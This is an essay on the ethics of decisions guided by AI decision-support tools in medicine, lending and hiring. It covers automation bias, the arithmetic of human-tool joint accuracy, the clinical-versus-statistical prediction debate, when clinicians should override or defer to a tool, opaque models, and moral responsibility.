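# The ethics of decisions guided by AI decision support in business and medicine

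## Decision support, automation bias and what justifies an advised decision

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a prediction, ranking or recommendation for a decision that the person formally makes. Doctors use such systems to read scans and estimate risks, banks use them to assess borrowers, and employers use them to sort applicants and supervise staff. Many of the ethical questions are old ones about taking advice, but the scale is newer. One tool may advise thousands of people who cannot see how it reached its output, and both the tool and its users change over the years. A decision practice is ethically sustainable if its operators can justify it to the people it affects, and can keep justifying it as use continues.

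In breast screening, software examines a mammogram and marks a region as suspicious. A radiologist compares the region with the rest of the image and with earlier scans, then decides whether to call the woman back for further tests. In recruitment, software reads a job application and returns a score, such as 62 out of 100, and a recruiter decides whom to interview. The radiologist can check the mark by inspecting that region, but a recruiter given only a score has to read the application to check it, which is the work the employer bought the software to save.

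Older instruments raised less of a problem. A laboratory analyser supplies a number that the clinician interprets, but current systems supply the interpretation itself, as Sánchez points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in diagnosis.

Under full automation, no person decides individual cases. Sánchez describes a trial in which an autonomous system screened 900 people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease of the retina, with no specialist reading the images at the point of care. The system correctly identified 87.2% of the people who had the disease and 90.7% of those who did not.

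In an office, it can be hard to tell decision support from automation. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, a paper on algorithmic advice in organisations, argues that a person who receives a tool's output can contribute to the decision only if she has other information. An algorithm can process thousands of credit applications an hour, while a bank employee needs several minutes to consider one. Meyer asks whether a human has made the decision if the employee sees the algorithm's output but has no independent information about the applicant. If the recommendation settles the matter regardless of who formally signs, it has displaced human judgement. Douer and Meyer (2020) proposed measuring the human share of a decision as the proportion of the reduction in uncertainty about a case that comes from the person. Few organisations would buy a tool that classified cases worse than its user does, and the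 human share shrinks quickly once the tool classifies them better.

### How many professionals use these tools

Headline figures on adoption overstate the use of decision support. In early 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), reported that 81% used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. The survey report, the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), describes the 81% as having "any awareness or use". That figure combines the 72% who had taken up at least one AI tool with the 9% who were uncertain which tools their practice offered. The 2023 survey had no "uncertain" answer, so the closer comparison is between 38% and 72%, which is still a large rise.

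Much of that use is reading and paperwork. About 39% of the physicians used AI for summaries of research and standards of care, and 30% used it for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. For assistive diagnosis, the category closest to AI flagging a scan, the figure was 17%, up from 12% in 2024. These figures are self-reported, and the AMA lengthened its list of uses from 15 to 17 for the 2026 survey, so small changes mean little.

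The highest figures for managers come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) paper *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), which draws on an employer survey in six countries. It covers any software that fully or partly automates a manager's traditional tasks, including software that only collects data on workers, and the tools need not contain AI. In the United States, 90% of managers worked at firms with at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and Japan's figure was 40%. Tools that evaluate workers were much rarer outside the United States, at 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan.

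Surveys that ask narrower questions report lower figures. EPRS (2025), the research service of the European Parliament, cites one survey in which algorithmic management affects 42.3% of EU workers and another in which 14.5% of firms use it. Desmarais (2025) reports in Euronews that a study for the European Commission found a quarter of European workplaces automate decisions that managers used to make. These surveys count different things and ask different people, so no single figure can serve as the adoption rate. EPRS adds that most current applications assist managers and formally leave the decision to them, which is the arrangement at issue here.

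### Automation bias and its origin in aviation

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output too much weight and contrary information too little. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a tool's wrong advice, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman for more tests because the software marked a harmless shadow. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour in an unmarked part of the image.

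Research on automation bias began in aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka ran experiments, partly with NASA, on how people work with automated aids. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to the agency, describes one in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that required a button press. Half had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. Out of 100 events, the aid was right on 88, failed to announce six and was wrong on six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map never did.

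Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the screen. They expected the aid to miss some events, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of them, when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

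Students who had the aid still did better on average, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those who worked alone. But the aid also produced errors that people hardly ever made without it, so looking only at the average or only at the errors would miss part of its effect.

Skitka's next experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error. Neither did displaying the word "Verify" or telling students that they must verify every directive. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but their omissions did not fall. Hospitals and personnel departments may differ from a laboratory task with students, but the result gives reason to doubt any safeguard that consists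 of a second signature.

People can rely on automation too little as well as too much. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is overreliance, from disuse, which is neglect of automation that would have helped. They traced much disuse to false alarms. They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) give an example of misuse and one of disuse. The navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

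Both worries also apply to medicine. Sánchez traces automation bias from aviation research to clinical decision support, where experiments have since measured how readily clinicians follow wrong advice. Disuse is common too, and Meyer cites a 2022 review in which clinicians used available decision support in an average of 34.2% of the events where they could have.

### Four questions to ask of an advised decision

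An advised decision can go well by luck and badly despite every care, so its outcome does not settle whether the person was justified in making it. Four questions help to separate the issues:

1. Did the evidence warrant relying on the tool for this kind of case?
2. Did the decision-maker consider the circumstances and values of the person affected?
3. Can someone explain the decision and answer for it?
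4. Can the affected person contest the decision, and can someone correct it?

They are a working framework and not settled doctrine. A philosopher or a regulator might merge some of them or add others.

Meyer argues that the value of a tool to an organisation depends on whether decisions are better with it than without it, and on how much the improvement matters. Sánchez makes a similar point about medicine, stressing that a model's accuracy does not show that clinicians reason more accurately when they use it. The radiologist therefore needs evidence about readers who use this software on patients like these, which a vendor's accuracy figure does not provide.

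Circumstances and values matter because a tool works only from recorded inputs, towards a target that somebody chose. It may not account for a patient's preference for comfort over a longer life, or for an applicant who spent a two-year gap in work nursing a parent. The target itself can also be badly chosen. Sánchez describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm that used past health spending as a proxy for illness. Because the health system spends less on Black patients who are equally ill, the algorithm recommended too few of them for extra care, even though it predicted spending accurately.

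Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for a decision to those entitled to ask. It differs from liability, a legal obligation to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, and a person can have either without the other. It also differs from moral responsibility, which some philosophers think nobody bears for certain harms. Saying "The system gave her a 62" reports deference, the adoption of a tool's verdict in place of one's own judgement, and does not explain the decision to the applicant. Sánchez endorses professional advice that clinicians should be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation on grounds other than that the system produced it, and should record those grounds. Many managers could not do so. In the OECD survey, 28% of those who used algorithmic management said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they could not follow the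 tool's logic.

To contest a decision, people must first know that an AI tool was involved. An applicant who doesn't know that software scored her, for example, can't challenge the score. Under the OECD's AI Principles, an intergovernmental standard from 2019, people should receive enough information to understand when they are dealing with an AI system and to challenge its outcomes. If the scoring is faulty, the organization should fix it as well as correct the applicant's file, because the same fault will affect later applicants.

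Someone who cares only about outcomes may object that only evidence justifies an advised decision and that the rest is useful at best. This objection has some force for the mammogram, since the radiologist and the patient want the same thing. It is much weaker for the job application, because the employer and the applicant may disagree about what a good outcome is, and an accuracy figure can't resolve that disagreement.

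### The arithmetic of reliance

Part of the question about evidence yields to simple arithmetic. Consider a decision with two options, one of them right. The tool is right with probability p. When it is right, the person follows it with probability c. When it is wrong, the person rejects it with probability d, and since only two options exist, rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one. The person and the tool together are then right with probability

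pc + (1 − p)d.

Suppose that the tool is right 90% of the time (p = 0.90), and that the person decides correctly in 95% of the cases where the tool is right (c = 0.95) and 30% of the cases where it is wrong (d = 0.30). Joint accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885, which is worse than the 0.90 of the tool alone. In a thousand decisions, the person corrects 30 of the tool's 100 errors but rejects 45 of its 900 correct answers, which leaves 15 fewer correct decisions.

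The person adds accuracy only if pc + (1 − p)d exceeds p, which requires d to exceed p(1 − c)/(1 − p). With these numbers the threshold is 0.45, so the person would have to catch nearly half of the tool's errors. The threshold rises steeply as tools improve. At p = 0.95, with c unchanged, the person would have to catch 95% of the errors, and at slightly higher p even catching every error would not make up for wrongly overriding one correct recommendation in twenty.

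The results for Skitka's students fit the formula well. The aid was right on 88% of events. The students responded correctly to about 94% of those and to 47% of the events on which the aid was silent or wrong. Their joint accuracy was therefore 88.7%, just above the aid's own. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were much less accurate than their tool. The tool was right on 75% of trials, while participants using it were right on about 62% in one condition and 67% in another. When they overrode it, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Accuracy was higher in the second condition because participants followed the tool more often; how often they caught its mistakes did not detectably change.

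That distinction is why there is a separate idea of appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A user who accepts everything from an accurate tool will score well, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) classes this as mere compliance. How often people follow a tool does not, by itself, show whether they rely on it appropriately. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a tool that is right two-thirds of the time and a user who follows it two-thirds of the time. If the user rejects exactly the wrong advice, joint accuracy is 100%, but if every rejection falls on right advice, it is 33.3%. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends measuring responses to correct and incorrect output separately, which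 amounts to reporting c and d.

The formula treats all errors as equal. Suppose that the 30 rescued cases are cancers that the software missed and the 45 spoiled ones are needless recalls. If a missed cancer is more than one and a half times as bad as a needless recall, the radiologist does more good than harm while lowering the accuracy figure. The formula also doesn't account for who suffers the errors, which may fall mostly on one group. It assumes a known right answer, but nobody ever finds out how a rejected job applicant would have done. It doesn't measure influence either. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance when the person's first judgement already agreed with the advice, so a high c may reflect a competent person as easily as a compliant one.

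Joint accuracy below the tool's own therefore does not prove that the person should be removed from the decision. Meyer reports a fairly consistent finding that a person with an aid does no better than whichever of the two is better alone. An organisation that keeps a person in the decision needs a reason that holds despite this finding, such as the person's knowledge of circumstances the tool cannot take in, or a duty to answer to the people affected. If the organisation claims that the person catches errors, it should be able to state d.

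### Why justification can lapse

Every quantity in the formula can change. A clinic whose doctors are right in 85% of cases unaided might adopt the tool from the worked example, since joint accuracy of 0.885 justifies the purchase. If the mix of patients then shifts and the tool's accuracy falls to 0.80, while the doctors treat its advice as before, joint accuracy becomes 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.82. The clinic now does worse than the 85% its doctors would achieve without the tool.

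Real models decay in this way. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from search terms, at first predicted the season quite well but later greatly overestimated it. Meyer concludes that organisations must re-evaluate such tools and adjust their procedures when predictions change. A tool can also perform poorly for a long time before anyone finds out. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before an independent evaluation found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Sánchez observes that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how a model performs across a population.

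In Meyer's account, people also change how they work once they have a tool. A manager may raise the caseload because the software saves time, which leaves less time for checking and lowers d. A person whose tool rarely fails will probably approve nearly everything, since a mistaken override brings blame that a mistaken approval may not. Regular use may also lead to deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided. If the doctors' unaided accuracy slips from 85% to 80%, the failing tool at 0.82 looks worthwhile again, although patients are no better off. A fair review therefore has to compare the accuracy of present decisions with the doctors' unaided accuracy both before the tool arrived and now.

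The answers to the other three questions can also change. A recruiter who had time to read each application in the first year may see only scores in the third, and the one employee who could explain the scoring may leave. The OECD's principles call for continual assessment of risk throughout a system's lifetime, so a single validation before purchase does not meet that standard.

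## When to follow, override or question a recommendation

A clinic may know how accurate its tool is on average, but its doctors still have to decide what to do when they disagree with its recommendation for a particular patient. They can follow the recommendation, override it, or re-examine the case. Psychologists studied a version of this choice long before machine learning, and their results remain the best argument for following the tool.

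### The case for following the formula

The early tools were simple. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 people released on parole in Illinois. For each person, he counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also predicted who would succeed on parole. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

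In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons. In every one, the statistical method did at least as well as informal judgement. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports a review of 136 studies of health and human behaviour, including diagnosis, parole violations and the bankruptcy of firms. Each study compared people's predictions with those of a mechanical procedure, which could be an equation, a table or a single cut-off.

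Grove and Meehl counted a study as favouring one side only if the difference in accuracy was large enough to matter, roughly 50% versus 60% correct. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 showed about equal accuracy and eight favoured the clinician. In most of the studies, the clinician had all the information the formula used and more. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, and the clinicians' training and experience made little difference.

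Nearly half of the studies found a tie, so the review does not show that formulas usually beat experts. But a tie still favours the formula if it costs less. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a US veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

Part of the explanation is that people are inconsistent. In a study by Goldberg, 29 clinicians judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted an equation to each clinician's judgements, and every equation predicted the psychiatric diagnosis better than its clinician did. Each equation applied the clinician's weights the same way every time, unlike the clinician. The effect is small, but 15 studies have replicated it.

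Grove and Meehl conclude from these results that a professional who cares about a client should use the method most likely to produce a good decision for that client. In their view, if she chooses a less accurate method because it feels warmer, she is using the client to satisfy her own feelings. Choosing a less accurate method therefore needs a defence, and "every person is unique" is not a good one. A patient considering surgery who asks how many people die on the operating table would be right to object if the doctor answered that percentages don't apply to unique individuals.

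In *The Ethics of Using or Not Using Statistical Prediction Rules*, Dawes (2002) argues that if a well-validated rule outperforms psychologists, they should use it, "totally absenting themselves from the prediction". He rejects even the compromise of using a formula to inform their own judgement. The philosophers Bishop and Trout argue that experts would sometimes do better to hand over their cases to a formula that a clever eight-year-old could work out.

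Many decisions involve more than prediction. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) begins with the example of Pennsylvania, where a parole board considers certain prisoners once they have served half of their maximum sentence. A formula may predict better than the board which prisoners will reoffend, but it can't determine how much risk the public should bear so that a prisoner can go home earlier.

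### When a special fact justifies an override

Meehl accepted that some facts should override a formula's prediction. If an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but a researcher learns that the professor has broken his leg and is in a hip cast, nobody should follow the equation. Psychologists still call such facts "broken legs".

Professionals may see too many cases as "broken legs", exceptions that justify overriding a formula. When a clinician and a formula agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were usually right in those cases, they would beat the formula overall. They rarely do, so Grove and Meehl infer that clinicians' overrides tend to be wrong.

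Grove and Meehl also notice a gap in this argument. Many disagreements arise because the clinician has weighed the same facts inconsistently, not because of a deliberate override. Those cases could hide a smaller number of good overrides, and Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two. They advise clinicians to set a high threshold for overriding. The hip cast and its effect on going to the cinema are both beyond doubt, but when a clinician has a hunch about a patient's character, both the trait and its effect are usually in doubt.

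How strong the special fact must be depends on how accurate the doctor and the tool are. Suppose that a decision has two options, that the tool is right in 90% of cases and an unaided doctor in 80%, and that their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases they disagree 260 times, and the tool is right in 180 of those cases and the doctor in 80. If she overrides the tool every time they disagree, she makes 100 fewer correct decisions than if she always follows it. An override is more likely to be right than wrong only if it rests on a fact that is more than 2.25 times as common in the cases where she is right as in those where the tool is right. The hip cast easily meets that standard. If the doctor and the tool are equally accurate, each is right in half of their disagreements, and quite weak evidence can be enough to decide between them.

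### Whether the output should replace the user's own reasons

Philosophers have long debated how far a layperson should defer to an expert, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies that debate to AI. It defines "AI preemptionism" as the view that the output of a recognised AI authority should replace the user's own reasons rather than be added to them. A system counts as an authority only if it is in a substantially better position than the user to answer the question and the user correctly believes that it is.

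The main support for this view is the track-record argument. If an authority reliably outperforms you, adopting its answer gives you the best chance of being right, and mixing in your own weaker evidence will only lower your accuracy. Dawes's advice to psychologists is much the same, and the doctor in the example above who has no special fact should also follow the tool.

Lange rejects preemptionism, and he thinks that three familiar objections to it become more serious with AI:

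- An authority can lack information that the user has. A tool's good record makes this easier to forget, because users may assume that it has already taken everything into account.
- People who defer completely can become stuck with a bad authority. A human expert may hesitate or contradict herself, which gives others a warning, but a tool usually gives no such signs.
- The user gives up her own grounds for a belief and may get nothing in return. A doctor who drops her reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis has a verdict but cannot say what supports it.

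A preemptionist can fairly reply to the first objection that a tool's track record already includes the errors it made because it lacked information. Grove and Meehl make a similar point, that statistics discount the influence of unknown factors. This reply works for typical cases, but it is much weaker when the user can see what information the tool lacks in the case before her, since an average over past cases then describes the wrong group. The reply also does not address the third objection, which concerns both the doctor's accuracy and her ability to answer to her patient.

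Lange's alternative is a total-evidence view, on which the tool's output is one reason among others, although often a weighty one. The user defers by default but withholds or revisits her deference under any of four conditions:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which the tool has a validated record.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors in the tool.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
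4. The user has independent reasons that the tool plausibly did not consider.

This is closer to preemptionism than its name suggests, because the user defers when none of the conditions holds. How often she overrides the tool depends largely on how strictly she reads the fourth condition. Almost every doctor knows something about a patient that no database contains, and Lange's wording covers only whether the tool missed a reason, not how strongly that reason bears on the answer. A doctor who invoked the condition freely would be making the overrides that Grove and Meehl warn against. It is safer to ask both whether the tool missed the fact and whether the fact would probably change the answer.

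Lange argues that his view also helps experts keep their skills, since they have to watch for the four conditions. He concedes that few current systems would qualify as authorities. Narrow medical imaging tools come close if they have undergone rigorous clinical validation and doctors can question odd results. For most other software, the question of complete deference does not arise yet.

### Three positions on disagreement and a case of embolism

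In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) use an invented case to examine what a doctor should do. A 75-year-old comes to an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a clot in an artery of the lung.

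As many as 30% of people with an untreated acute embolism die. The standard treatment is an anticoagulant, or blood thinner, which can itself cause major bleeding. Small clots like this one may not always need treatment, especially in patients who bleed easily, and clinical guidelines allow the doctor some discretion.

The hospital has used a tool called PE-TER for over five years, and it performs about as well as human clinicians. It recommends a full dose of anticoagulant. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient is stable but worried about anticoagulants after bad experiences with them.

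**Deference.** Pozzi and colleagues attribute this position to Grote and Berens (2020) and to Bjerring and Busch (2021), who are more hesitant than the label implies. Grote and Berens imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify the same skin lesion differently and are equally confident. Without knowing how the algorithm reached its result, the dermatologist can't easily tell how much weight to give it. Grote and Berens suggest that deferring would be reasonable, because the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. Bjerring and Busch assume that the AI system is superior, and conclude that a doctor who meets her obligations as a reasoner will adopt its verdict. But they think that doing so will violate central principles of patient-centred medicine.

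The argument from accuracy gives Dr Parker little reason to defer. PE-TER is no more accurate than doctors, so on the assumptions used earlier each would be right in about half of their disagreements. The two also have different information. PE-TER compares the patient's data with the records and outcomes of similar patients, while Dr Parker can see how the patient looks and hear what the patient fears. Lange's conditions support the same conclusion, because a comparably reliable human disagrees and PE-TER's recommendation probably doesn't take the patient's worries into account. Dr Parker would have more reason to defer to a tool that clearly outperformed doctors, at least about the risks.

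Many ethical and legal guidelines require that a person be able to overrule an AI system. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance, for example, calls for clinicians to be able to override AI decisions. Pozzi and colleagues object that such guidelines do not specify when overruling is appropriate. They cite an accident on the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, where a human overruled a computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. They found little research on comparable harm in medicine.

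Dr Parker therefore learns that she may reject the recommendation, but not whether she should. The criticism is fair but limited, since guidelines that let a doctor overrule a recommendation don't also have to specify when she should. Habitually overruling recommendations is harmful, however. For example, PE-TER's output might prompt Dr Parker to consider a short course of anticoagulant, an option between the two original plans, which she would miss if she dismissed the output at once.

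Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose a "rule of disagreement", which requires a second physician's opinion if an AI system's diagnosis contradicts the first physician's. They argue that two doctors can explain their views to each other and share responsibility for the result, which a doctor and a tool cannot do.

Pozzi and colleagues reply that an embolism needs prompt treatment, and that the second doctor might recommend a third option, such as a clot-dissolving drug. The point about delay seems weak here, because Dr Parker plans to withhold treatment and monitor the patient. A short conversation with a colleague would add little risk to that plan.

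A better objection is that the rule applies only when doctor and tool disagree. If both make the same mistake, nobody reviews the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025) call this "false confirmation" and warn that it can strengthen a doctor's belief in a wrong decision. A hospital could reduce the problem by also sending a second doctor a sample of the cases where doctor and tool agree.

Pozzi and colleagues want doctors to identify what kind of disagreement they have before trying to resolve it. Dr Parker and PE-TER may be using different evidence, or they may agree on the evidence but give the history of bleeding different weight. They may also differ over which outcomes matter most. If evidence is missing, the doctor can repeat a test or order a new one. If they agree on the scan and differ only on treatment, she should tell the patient about the embolism and explain the uncertainty.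 In *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, Hirmiz (2024) gives such tools a similarly modest role, calling an assistive system an "epistemic nudge" rather than the clinician's superior, inferior or peer.

This advice fits the case better than any of the three rules, but it has two weaknesses. First, Pozzi and colleagues present the short course of anticoagulant as a productive result of the disagreement, but a treatment isn't better just because it falls halfway between two others. Grove and Meehl quote a statistician's joke that if some people held that the earth turns from east to west and others from west to east, a few well-meaning citizens would suggest that it does a little of both. Dr Parker needs evidence that short courses work for patients like hers.

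The second weakness is that Pozzi and colleagues oppose any standard protocol for handling disagreements. That leaves much to discretion, which performed poorly in Meehl's comparisons. A hospital can give doctors this freedom and still require them to record why they overrode the tool. It can then count how often the overrides turned out well, a task Grove and Meehl thought a supervised clerk could do.

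### Value choices inside a recommendation

Both plans for the embolism are cautious, the full dose for someone who mainly fears a clot and monitoring for someone who mainly fears a bleed. More data would not necessarily resolve the disagreement.

As an invented example, suppose that giving 100 such patients a full dose prevents three dangerous clots and causes four major bleeds. The full dose is then the better choice only if a clot is more than one and a third times as bad as a bleed. Clinical studies can estimate the number of clots and bleeds, but not how bad one is relative to the other. Any tool that recommends a treatment, rather than only reporting the risks, has a ratio of this kind built in. Its developers may have set the ratio by choosing an outcome to optimise, or the tool may have learned it from doctors' past decisions.

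The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall raised this problem in *Computer Knows Best?* (2019), which discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. She argued that medicine risks moving back towards paternalism if the value judgements in such a system are fixed and hidden. She called for "value-flexible" tools that respond to each patient's goals. If PE-TER worked this way, its recommendation might change once Dr Parker entered how strongly the patient wished to avoid another bleed.

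A doctor who separates risks from values can accept Meehl's argument about predicting the risks. She can defer to a well-validated tool on the chances of a clot and a bleed, and then ask the patient how bad each would be. If the patient chooses monitoring, the doctor has not overridden the prediction.

A patient's remark about a bad experience with anticoagulants can be evidence about risk or an expression of preference. If the patient had a haemorrhage, the remark is evidence of a higher risk of bleeding, and Dr Parker should ask whether PE-TER's estimate already includes it. If the patient dreads another bleed more than a clot, no track record can show that preference to be wrong. The high threshold for overriding a formula makes sense for evidence about risk but doesn't apply to preferences.

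Asking patients for their values has limits. Someone who is frightened and short of breath may not have settled views on how to weigh the risk of clots against the risk of bleeding, and may want the doctor to decide. The decision is then at least made by someone who knows there is a choice to make.

### Reliable tools that give no reasons

Many current tools are opaque, meaning that users, and often developers, cannot follow how an input produced an output. The philosopher Alex London defended the use of such tools in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argued that opaque decisions are more common in medicine than critics realise, and that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, verified results can matter more than the ability to explain them.

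Durán and Jongsma reach a similar position in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). As Lange summarises it, trust in AI depends on whether the outputs are reliable and does not necessarily require transparency. A user can look for indicators of reliability outside the algorithm, as Pozzi and colleagues put it, and be justified in believing a result she can't trace.

This is persuasive when the question is settled and the answer can be checked. A doctor who reads that a tool has found nearly every case of an eye disease in patients like hers has a good reason to believe its next result. But the older evidence does not automatically apply to opaque models. Anyone could inspect Burgess's count of 21 factors, and the best results in Grove and Meehl's review came from weighted sums. An opaque model may be more accurate than either, but it needs its own evidence of accuracy.

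Opacity also makes it hard for a doctor who disagrees with a recommendation to know whether the system has already considered her reason. Suppose that Dr Parker wants to reject the full dose because of the patient's earlier bleeding. She will count that history twice if she rejects a dose that already allows for it, but she will ignore it if she follows a recommendation that does not. She cannot work out which mistake she is about to make from evidence of PE-TER's overall reliability. Grote and Berens describe this kind of problem when they discuss how hard it is to weigh an unexplained result. Pozzi and colleagues add that the problem gets worse as tools take in more kinds of data, because doctors then know less about how much each factor counted.

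A list of the tool's inputs would at least show Dr Parker whether the record of bleeding was available to the tool, though not how heavily it counted in the recommendation. Providing the list wouldn't require explaining the model. Experiments are needed to test whether fuller explanations improve doctors' decisions in practice, and Pozzi and colleagues mention signs that such explanations may give users a false sense of justification.

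Critics of opaque tools also point to the doctor's duty to explain her choice of treatment to the patient. London's argument is a partial answer, since "this method has worked for nine in ten patients like you" is a real reason, and patients accept such reasons about drugs. But it is a reason to trust the method, and the patient may want to know why the method gave this result. For a choice between treatments, the doctor also has to explain how the harms were weighed, which a reliability figure doesn't show.

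### Refusing a loan

Businesses have long relied on formulas. Grove and Meehl describe how an insurance company has a physician examine an applicant, but follows the actuarial figures if the physician's recommendation conflicts with a strong statistical finding. A bank could treat its loan officers' recommendations the same way.

A hypothetical bank earns €1,000 on a loan if the borrower repays and loses €9,000 if the borrower defaults. It breaks even when 10% of borrowers default, so it refuses anyone whose estimated risk is higher. Its tool estimates one applicant's risk at 12%. The loan officer sees that the applicant's income fell last year because she was on parental leave, and that she has since returned to a full-time job.

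If the tool recorded the fall in income but not the return to work, the officer has relevant information that the tool lacked, and payslips can confirm it. She should still ask whether returning to work makes repayment much more likely. A good impression from an interview would not be enough reason to override the tool. She has more time than Dr Parker, so a second opinion is easier to get, but it will be of little use if the second officer sees only the score.

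The moral argument for accuracy is weaker in lending than in medicine. Grove and Meehl base the duty to use the best method on concern for the client's good, and a more accurate estimate of the risk of bleeding does help the patient. A more accurate estimate of the risk of default mainly helps the bank, though it may also spare the applicant a debt that she can't repay. But if the estimate is correct, 88 out of 100 people like her would have repaid their loans, and the bank refuses all of them. The bank doesn't consider any of those refusals a mistake, but the 88 may disagree.

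The applicant also has no say over the values in the recommendation. Dr Parker can describe the risks of each treatment and let the patient choose one or refuse both. The bank, however, sets its cut-off by its own gains and losses, without counting what the loan would have been worth to the applicant, and she cannot reject a refusal.

For the same reason, relying on an accurate tool that can't explain its recommendations is harder to defend in lending. A patient who takes a drug that nobody fully understands mostly wants to know whether it works, but a loan applicant wants to know why the bank refused her, whether its information was correct and what she could change before applying again. She can't learn any of this from the tool's accuracy across all applicants.

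Even the track-record argument is weaker, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its records are therefore poor for applicants just above the cut-off, where an officer is most likely to consider overriding the tool. To show that the tool judges those applicants better than its officers do, the bank would have to lend to some of them and see who repays.

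## Who is morally responsible for an advised decision

A doctor can have good reasons to follow an AI tool and still harm a patient by doing so. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) presents a hypothetical case in which a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant. A tool that diagnoses tumours more accurately than he does classifies it as benign with high confidence. He defers to the tool and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies because treatment comes too late. Without the tool, the radiologist would have acted on his suspicion.

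Grove and Meehl would probably defend his choice, since he used the more accurate method. The patient's family will still want to know whether anyone is to blame and who should answer to them.

### Knowledge and control

Under most theories of moral responsibility, a person is responsible for what she does only if she knows certain facts about it and has enough control over it. Ignorance or lack of control excuses her only if it is not her own fault, so a doctor who never read a tool's instructions is not excused by not knowing its limits.

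Many current tools are learned models, which developers fit to past cases instead of writing the rules by hand. With such a model, there may be no single person who has all the relevant knowledge. The developers of a model that reads scans may know that it misses one tumour in 40, but not in which patients. The radiologist knows the patient but can't tell whether the model has missed a tumour in that patient's scan.

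The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes US judges who consulted risk scores in parole and sentencing decisions without fully understanding how the software calculated them, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. A court that bought such a tool could have required the vendor to disclose the method as a condition of purchase, so its ignorance was easier to prevent than the radiologist's and is a weaker excuse.

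Control also comes in degrees, because a user who is formally allowed to override a tool may lack the time or the independent information to do so.

Even people who have the right information and the power to speak may defer to others who have a more advanced system. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 passengers. The crews of two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but their captains did not dispute the cruiser's identification, because they thought its sophisticated Aegis defence system gave its crew information they lacked. Whether the captains deserve blame depends largely on whether it was reasonable to trust Aegis that much.

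### Accountability before machine learning

Philosophers were asking who is responsible for computer-aided decisions long before machine learning was common. In *Accountability and Computer Decision Systems* (1995), Deborah Johnson and John Mulvey used a short hypothetical scenario to examine how norms guide our judgements of responsibility and what each party owed the others because of its role. According to the abstract, reproduced in Elon University's database of technology predictions, they concluded that system designers should set standards of behaviour as part of becoming a profession.

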